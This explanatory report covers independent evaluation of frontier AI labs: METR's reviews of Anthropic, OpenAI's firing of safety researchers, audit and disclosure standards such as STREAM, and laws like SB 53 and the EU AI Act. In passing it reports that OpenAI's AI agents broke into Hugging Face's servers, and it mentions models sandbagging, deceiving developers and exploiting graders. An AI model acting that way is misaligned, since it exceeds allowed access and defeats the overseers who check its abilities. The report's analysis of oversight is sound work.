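AI companies have had varying control over what METR publishes about them. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any part of the text or stop publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important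 to its conclusions beyond what the text notes.

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because, without it, readers can't tell a complete report from one whose worst findings were removed. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI illustrates the problem, since it prevented Epoch AI for several weeks from revealing who had paid for its benchmark.

In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research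 centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties.

The objection about authority is the most serious, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't throw out its supervisor. The social ties are a good reason for caution, but METR's record is evidence that they haven't made it timid. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate" in a review that Anthropic had the power to block. That record may be incomplete, though, because outsiders wouldn't know about a review that a company had blocked.

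Money can create the same pressure. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, which sells services built on Claude under a partnership the two companies announced in 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but unfavorable findings about Claude could hurt its sales of those services.

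### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Kelvin Chan's Associated Press article, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three employees it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it hasn't specified what the employees did. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had done it. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development.

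Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

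The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs confidentiality rules, and someone could break them while doing legitimate safety work, so parts of both accounts could be true. But the dispute could weaken outside checks whichever side is right, because an employee who doesn't know what got Korbak fired may tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could make this less likely by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share with evaluators.

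### Governments, nonprofits and companies

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they can bring in security agencies that know how real attackers work. But governments have their own interests. America's testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry. Government testers also can't always publish what they find.

Nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI usually explain their methods in more detail, so other researchers can find mistakes in them. But these groups are small, and if only a few people can do a certain kind of evaluation, they may not be able to handle several launches in the same month. SecureBio, which Anthropic also uses, deals with this partly by specializing in biological risks.

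Commercial evaluators can hire faster and handle sensitive material under contract, but they need repeat business. A developer that dislikes a harsh result can take its next model to another evaluator. Even when an evaluator pays for its own public tests, as Gray Swan does, the companies it ranks are still potential customers.

It helps to have evaluators with different weaknesses. If a government institute and a nonprofit get the same result from separate tests, political pressure or friendship with the developer is unlikely to explain both results.

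### Proposals for better audits

METR's October and November assessments could get nearly the same headline, "METR agrees that risk was low", but the first was a relatively light reading of one document, and the second followed eleven weeks of access to data and staff. A grading system would show that difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

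In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks people are talking about auditing before the science is ready to support it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to act more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

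Publishing the evidence would also let people check the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra considers METR's report on the Hugging Face incident close to the ideal of full disclosure, though it left out the prompts and code. The November assessment is much further from that ideal because of Anthropic's redactions.

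The two proposals complement each other. A high grade could show how deeply the auditors had looked, but it couldn't make a vague claim precise, so standards for evaluators should also require companies to define each claim, and say what result would count against it, before an audit starts.

Developers have reasonable security objections to giving outsiders deep access. Each outsider is another person who could leak a model's weights or be hacked, and some test results would help someone make a weapon. If evaluators use accounts on the company's own systems, fewer copies of sensitive files circulate, and the company has more control over what evaluators see and a record of every file they open.

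Cost is a bigger problem for small developers than for the leading ones, which spend billions on computing. Even the cheapest of ARC Prize's runs with Astra cost more than $17,000, and it covered only one benchmark and included no staff interviews. A sensible rule would be to reserve full audits for models near a safety threshold and use reruns and held-out tests for the rest.

The hardest objection to outside checks is that they are slow. METR published its findings on Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A quicker check may be too shallow, as Apollo Research warned when it had only three days with Astra. Evaluators who already work inside a company could start before a model is finished, but they would still have to wait for the company to decide what to redact.

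## What developers should disclose, and what the law requires

An outside review may appear months after a launch, or not at all. Until then, readers depend on what the developer publishes. A few lines of detail beside each score would let them do most of the checks themselves.

### A minimum disclosure

The table lists what a developer should publish with every score. The example entries describe an invented model that got 71% on an invented programming benchmark.

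| Item | Example entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant | The version on sale, with safety filters on; 6 refusals count as failures | A score from a model that customers can't get |
| Harness | The company's coding product, with its standard instructions | A lead that comes from the software around the model |
| Tools | Command line, no internet access | Answers that the model looked up |
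| Reasoning effort | High, with a limit of 2 million tokens per task | A score that costs more than most customers would pay |
| Attempts | One per task | Success within several tries, presented as success on one |
| Number of test items | 400, the whole benchmark | A percentage that rests on a few tasks or an easy subset |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from 67% to 75% | A lead that could be luck |
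| Contamination checks | 69% on the 300 tasks newer than the training cutoff, 77% on the other 100 | Remembered answers |
| Treatment of cheating | 8 runs count as failures; the score would be 73% if they counted as successes | Points from exploiting the grader |
| Elicitation | Two weeks of prompt tuning on separate tasks; score still rising at the token limit | An ability that light testing missed |
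| Log of revisions | October 9: up from 69% after a fix to the grading of 8 tasks | Figures that change without explanation |

A reader could see from these entries, for instance, that the model scored 8 points higher on the older tasks, which might mean that it remembered some answers. But the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

The developer should give the same details for every rival in its table, or name the source of any score it copied. It should also log every change with the date and reason. Without such a log, Forlini had to compare archived copies of OpenAI's launch page to find the revised Astra figures.

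A rule-out claim needs one more entry: the result that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion.

Published results rarely come with this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks and grouped them by model, benchmark and measure. Of these groups, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, 95.6% lacked the limit on output length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

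Part of this gap may be clerical, since the results came from databases that collect scores from many places, and some settings may not have been copied over. But a buyer who looks up a score in one of those databases still can't see the missing settings.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be random, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing the evaluation settings.

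### How STREAM grades a report

The most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test is about, what score would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question.
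- **Test construction, grading and scoring:** how many questions there are, who wrote the answer key and how far graders agree.
- **Model elicitation:** which version the testers used, which safeguards were on and how they tried to draw out its full ability.
- **Model performance:** the average or best score, its uncertainty and the results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance:** how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison.
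- **Results interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to study the results before release and whether they disagreed.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so a single test doesn't have to meet all 28. For each criterion that applies, a report gets half a point if it gives the minimum information, a full point if it gives all the information the standard specifies, and no points if it gives less than the minimum.

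Under the criterion on elicitation methods, for example, a system card that reports a virology test gets no credit if its only description of the method is "we used expert-written prompts and web search", because this omits how the testers sampled answers and whether they used a harness. If the card adds that they kept the best of five answers and used no harness, it meets the minimum and earns half a point.

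For the full point, the company also has to explain how it designed the prompts, show some of them if it can, and give the temperature and the limits on time or tokens. If it trained the model further for the test, it has to describe the training data. McCaslin and colleagues include an example of a good answer, which reports a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. Extra tokens have raised scores considerably on hacking tasks, so a reader could reasonably ask how a higher limit would have affected the result.

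A company may leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. It can still earn credit if it shows those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms in the report that the work was sound.

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test or the model, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test or a dangerous model. The scoring is also crude, since a report earns as much for stating the number of questions as for stating what would have disproved its conclusion. Readers should therefore check which criteria a report missed before looking at its total.

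### What three developers left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that remained after combining alternatives, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one card for at least one test, and no card met the other seven.

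The individual cards did much worse than that combined figure suggests. On their best-reported tests, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 card 11 of 23, and the Gemini card 5 of 19. Each card included details that the others lacked, so each company could have improved its own by copying its rivals' reporting practices.

None of the three cards included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have disproved its conclusions. These omissions are serious when a developer claims to have ruled out a capability, because a reader needs all of this information to judge whether a low score means the model is weak.

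Smaller omissions mattered too. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every right answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI had no published recommendation to follow at the time.

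Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers of the original chart could see that Gemini was improving, but not that it was already about as good as the experts.

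The study is small, and its three authors also helped write STREAM. They chose companies whose reporting was already among the best, and the cards came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time. At least one omission has persisted, though. Anthropic also didn't say in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 what result would have reversed its conclusion.

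Companies may resist naming a result that would signal much higher risk, because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues suggest that they publish an indicative set of such results and remain free to revise it. That seems a fair compromise, because readers could see when a company changed the set and ask why.

### The law in December 2026

STREAM is voluntary. The laws that bind developers were mostly written for other purposes, and none covers every kind of false capability claim.

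| Law | Overclaims | Underclaims | Who enforces it | Use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Mainly in what developers tell the regulator | Yes, about severe risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | Several have signed the code |
| California's SB 53 | Only about catastrophic risk | Only about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | Investigation of a hack at OpenAI |
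| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | State attorney general | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US consumer-protection law | Yes | If they mislead customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states | Best-known AI cases involve smaller companies |
| US securities law | Yes | If they mislead investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and investors | Best-known AI cases involve smaller companies |

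The European rules do the most to address weak testing. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each such model, use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, match what likely attackers could do, and reduce the chance that a model is sandbagging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

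Unlike the voluntary code, the Act is binding. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds including giving the regulator misleading information. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these powers, which leaves little time for a case to have concluded. Exaggerated advertising to European customers falls mostly under ordinary consumer law.

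### California's ban on misleading statements

California's law is narrower but directly covers what companies say. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can include all of this in a system card. The main duties began on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

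"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

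The law forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about this risk or how they manage it. The ban covers both a company that hides evidence its model could help make a nerve agent and one that invents such an ability for publicity. It doesn't cover a false claim that a model can do a customer's accounts.

A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect a company that tested a model lightly and sincerely believed the low score. The law sets no minimum for elicitation and requires only summaries, so a company might comply by publishing a system card that would earn very little credit under STREAM.

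Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under the same clause.

SB 53 covers models that customers can't see. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law also forbids them to punish safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so the law may not protect an employee whose company objects to what they told METR.

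OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an early test of California's AI safety law, SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. All but one of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

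California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI and announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had issued one in August over OpenAI's oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Both announcements concern what OpenAI's models did, and neither accuses the company of misstating their capabilities.

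AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. All three laws focus on severe risks, so a customer who bought a disappointing coding assistant would need to seek a remedy under other laws.

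### Exaggeration to customers and investors

American consumer law already forbids deceptive advertising for any product. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The FTC said Workado had built the detector for academic writing. Readers would have found the same problem if they had asked what kind of text the 98% referred to.

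Securities law covers similar claims made to investors. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of telling investors that AI was completing purchases when workers overseas were making most of them by hand.

None of these companies builds frontier models, and their alleged claims were simply false. Overclaims in frontier launches are usually harder to prosecute. A court would probably treat "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" as a boast too vague to disprove. Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games was accurate, and OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it used its own harness. A regulator could still argue that the table as a whole misled customers, because the legal test is the overall impression.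 But the regulator would have to prove that the difference mattered to customers.

Going public would expose an AI developer to more legal risk. Forlini mentions a possible stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2027. A company that sells shares to the American public can be liable for a material misstatement in its registration documents even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. This applies to understated dangers as well as exaggerated abilities.

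The FTC is also looking at frontier developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* refers to reports in the autumn of 2026 that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and others. Duball describes the probe as one of a series of inquiries into cybersecurity practices, so it isn't evidence of a case about benchmark scores.

### Leaks, trade secrets and very long reports

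Developers have some good reasons to publish less. Publishing test questions can lead to contamination, but most of the minimum list, such as the fact that a test has 400 items or that the model got one attempt at each, reveals no questions. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single sample question from a secret test carries far less risk than publishing the whole set, and gives readers a good idea of how hard the test is.

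Some details could help an attacker, such as the name of a pathogen or a prompt that gets around a safety filter. The company can black out those parts, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it published sample questions about biological threats. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with companies' testing to flag criteria that might be too sensitive, then changed or removed those criteria.

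Trade secrets are a harder problem because good elicitation methods are commercially valuable. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets, and anything that would endanger security, from the documents it has to publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the redaction was justified.

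The usual answer to all three concerns is confidential disclosure, in which a developer shows the sensitive parts to an auditor, the European AI Office or the state of California and publishes the rest. This works well for prompts and dangerous questions, but readers have to trust that the recipient understood the material and would object if it was poor. California's filings on internal use go to an emergency-management office and are exempt from public-records requests. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, a confidential filing may not be evidence that anyone has checked the material.

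More disclosure can also make the important facts harder to find. Adding another hundred pages to Mythos Preview's system card wouldn't have helped people who read only Anthropic's blog post, which left out the two bugs behind the Firefox score.

A short summary in a fixed format would help more, as long as the long report remains available. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise one for general-purpose models. Reuel and colleagues have built a working version with a plain-language mode for officials and other non-specialists. If a developer hasn't published its prompts, for example, the page displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A fixed format shows readers when a company has left out an awkward fact, which they can easily miss in ordinary prose.

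A voluntary form can also make honest companies look worse than silent ones. Cursor and the makers of Soofi S both admitted that their training data was contaminated and withheld the affected scores, while a rival that never checked could keep advertising its own. California's legislature made a version of this argument for mandatory reports, noting that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent and sufficient. But SB 53 applies that reasoning only to catastrophic risk, so a developer in California can still publish an ordinary benchmark score without disclosing whether it checked for contamination.
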